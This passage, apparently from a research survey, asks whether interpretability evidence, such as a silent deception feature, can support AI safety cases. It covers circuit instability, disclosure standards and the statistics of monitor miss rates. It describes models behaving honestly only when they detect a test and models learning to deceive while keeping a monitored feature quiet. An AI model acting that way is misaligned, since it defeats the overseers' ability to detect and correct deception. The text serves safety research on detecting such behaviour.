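The argument for requiring internal evidence is that behavioural tests can fail to distinguish an honest model from one that is honest only when it detects a test. If the two give identical answers in every test, more tests of the same kind cannot separate them, but their internal computations must differ somewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly argues that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but does not. The survey also says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to fill this gap.

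Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach, including interpretability, is likely to give high reliability, but that interpretability is still worth having as one layer of defence among several. Even a mediocre internal monitor is useful if it catches some of the deceptive models that behavioural tests miss. Suppose the tests miss 20% of deceptive models and the monitor misses half. If the misses are independent, only 10% get past both, but if the monitor misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through.

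Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme judges interpretability by results on proxy tasks, chosen so that success on them would bring researchers closer to a final goal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* objects that success on a proxy justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations for that success that would not carry over to the real goal. For example, a deception probe might succeed in the laboratory by detecting artificial-sounding scenarios, then fail in ordinary use. This is a good objection to relying on a single proxy, but it has less force against a programme that keeps changing the proxies and checks whether methods still work.

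Others doubt that current methods can support a safety claim at all, and the instability of circuits is strong evidence for their view. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran automatic circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using three small language models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as

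overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit.

The average overlap was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. In one case, changing how the method combined scores and replaced activations cut the overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086. A safety case that relied on the absence of some connection could therefore pass or fail depending on which prompts the auditors drew.

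Some of this instability comes from fast approximations. But when Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the importance of a connection still typically varied between prompts by about half its average. They acknowledge that a core of important connections might stay stable while the others change, since their measure counts all connections equally. Their results also concern circuits, so they are not direct evidence against monitoring a single feature.

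All three camps could accept what Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where doubts raised by internal evidence led to a call for better tests. But they disagree about whether the absence of an internal warning sign should count as evidence of safety.

### Proposed standards

Lin and Liu found no dedicated statement of identification assumptions in any paper they audited. They propose a disclosure rule under which researchers would state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, either test or stress each core assumption or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. The rule exempts papers that make only descriptive claims. A safety case can hardly use that exemption, because it depends on predicting what a model will do.

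*Causality is Key* proposes a limit on wording, which it illustrates with refusal, a model's declining of a harmful request:

- If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there.
- If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher may say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not follow that the effect extends to new ways of getting round safeguards.
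- If a model complied with one particular harmful prompt, the researcher may ask what change would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that run and not automatically to others.

Safety cases often need answers of the third kind, which *Causality is Key* calls largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic about one part of the problem, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with a single activation changed, and Méloux and colleagues treat the effect of a fixed replacement on one input as exactly computable. It is harder to decide which edit corresponds to "the same model, but with no tendency to deceive".

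*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds randomized controls and notes that many take little compute even for large models. Researchers can rotate a layer's activations at random, reset the weights of one block or shuffle the labels, all without retraining the model. The paper also recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one. In a safety case, the safety claim should then hold under all of those explanations.

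| Standard | Error it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed assumptions | Readers mistake a good score for proof of a cause | Assumptions that authors list but never seriously test |
| Wording limited by the type of evidence | A local effect becomes a general mechanism | Badly run experiments |
| Randomized controls | The method finds the same pattern in networks that learned nothing | Rival explanations of the trained network |
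| Repeated analysis on resampled data | The result depends on a few prompts | An error that every repetition shares |
| Predictions fixed in advance | Researchers adjust the feature or threshold to fit the result | Predictions too easy to fail |
| Held-out settings | The result holds only where researchers developed it | Settings that nobody sampled |

Only the resampling standard has a proposed threshold. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable. Testing in held-out settings matters most for deployment, and *Causality is Key* gives several reasons to require it, including that some edits stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt. A feature needs all of these safeguards if the main argument depends on it, but only a few if it is just a lead for further investigation.

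### When a deception feature stays silent

A developer can infer from an inactive deception feature that the model was not deceiving only if the feature activates whenever the model deceives. The usual evidence for a feature's label, from top-activating examples and steering, concerns what happens when the feature is active, so it doesn't rule out deception while the feature is inactive.

| Premise | Test | Result that would count against it |
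|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to the act of deceiving and not just to words about it | Have the model mislead someone in neutral language | Silence |
| It responds to every relevant kind of deception | Use models trained to deceive in known ways, including kinds that played no part in choosing the feature | Silence during any of them |
| The model cannot easily deceive without it | Remove the feature during known deception | The deception continues |
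| "Silent" has a fixed meaning | Set the layer, tokens and threshold before looking | A slightly different threshold reverses the verdict |
| The relation holds in deployment | Try real tasks, other languages and long agent runs, and repeat after further training | More misses than in the laboratory |
| The model has not learned to keep the feature quiet | Train or prompt it to deceive while the feature stays silent | Someone succeeds |

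The third test is the hardest to interpret. A feature that reliably accompanies deception still works as a monitor even if it doesn't cause the deception. But if removing the feature doesn't stop the deception, there is less reason to expect the two to occur together in a new setting.

Passing one test may raise confidence only moderately. Take the premise that the feature responds to every relevant kind of deception, and suppose that it starts with a probability of 0.5. A good feature would pass the chosen test 90% of the time, and a bad one 30% of the time. After a pass, the probability is

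(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

A second pass on an independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to 0.9, but a second test with the same blind spot as the first could leave it at 0.75. If the first test were so easy that it passed 80% of bad features, a pass would raise the probability only to about 0.53. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a safety case should report how often a test passes false claims. Researchers can measure that rate with planted models.

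Even a probability of 0.75 per premise is low for an argument that needs six premises. If the premises were independent, the probability that all six hold would be 0.75⁶, or about 0.18. At 0.95 per premise, it would be about 0.74.

Repeated success also leaves room for rare failures. If the feature misses a fraction p of deceptive episodes, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence:

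- 100 trials without a miss allow a miss rate of up to about 3%.
- 300 trials allow about 1%.
- Ruling out one miss in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

The same bound applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not misbehave on any of 100 honeypots but could still misbehave on up to about 3% of similar prompts. In both cases, the trials have to resemble the setting the claim covers. A hundred small variations on one scenario provide much less information than a hundred different scenarios.

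A monitor with a substantial miss rate can still be worth having. Suppose that a model deceives in 1% of conversations, and that the feature misses 20% of these and gives false alarms in 1% of honest ones. When the feature stays silent, the probability of deception is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.2%.

If a detector that misses 20% of known cases of deception finds none in a model, the developer can write that this result makes deception about five times less likely, but not that the model wasn't deceiving. Stating the miss rate lets another team check it.
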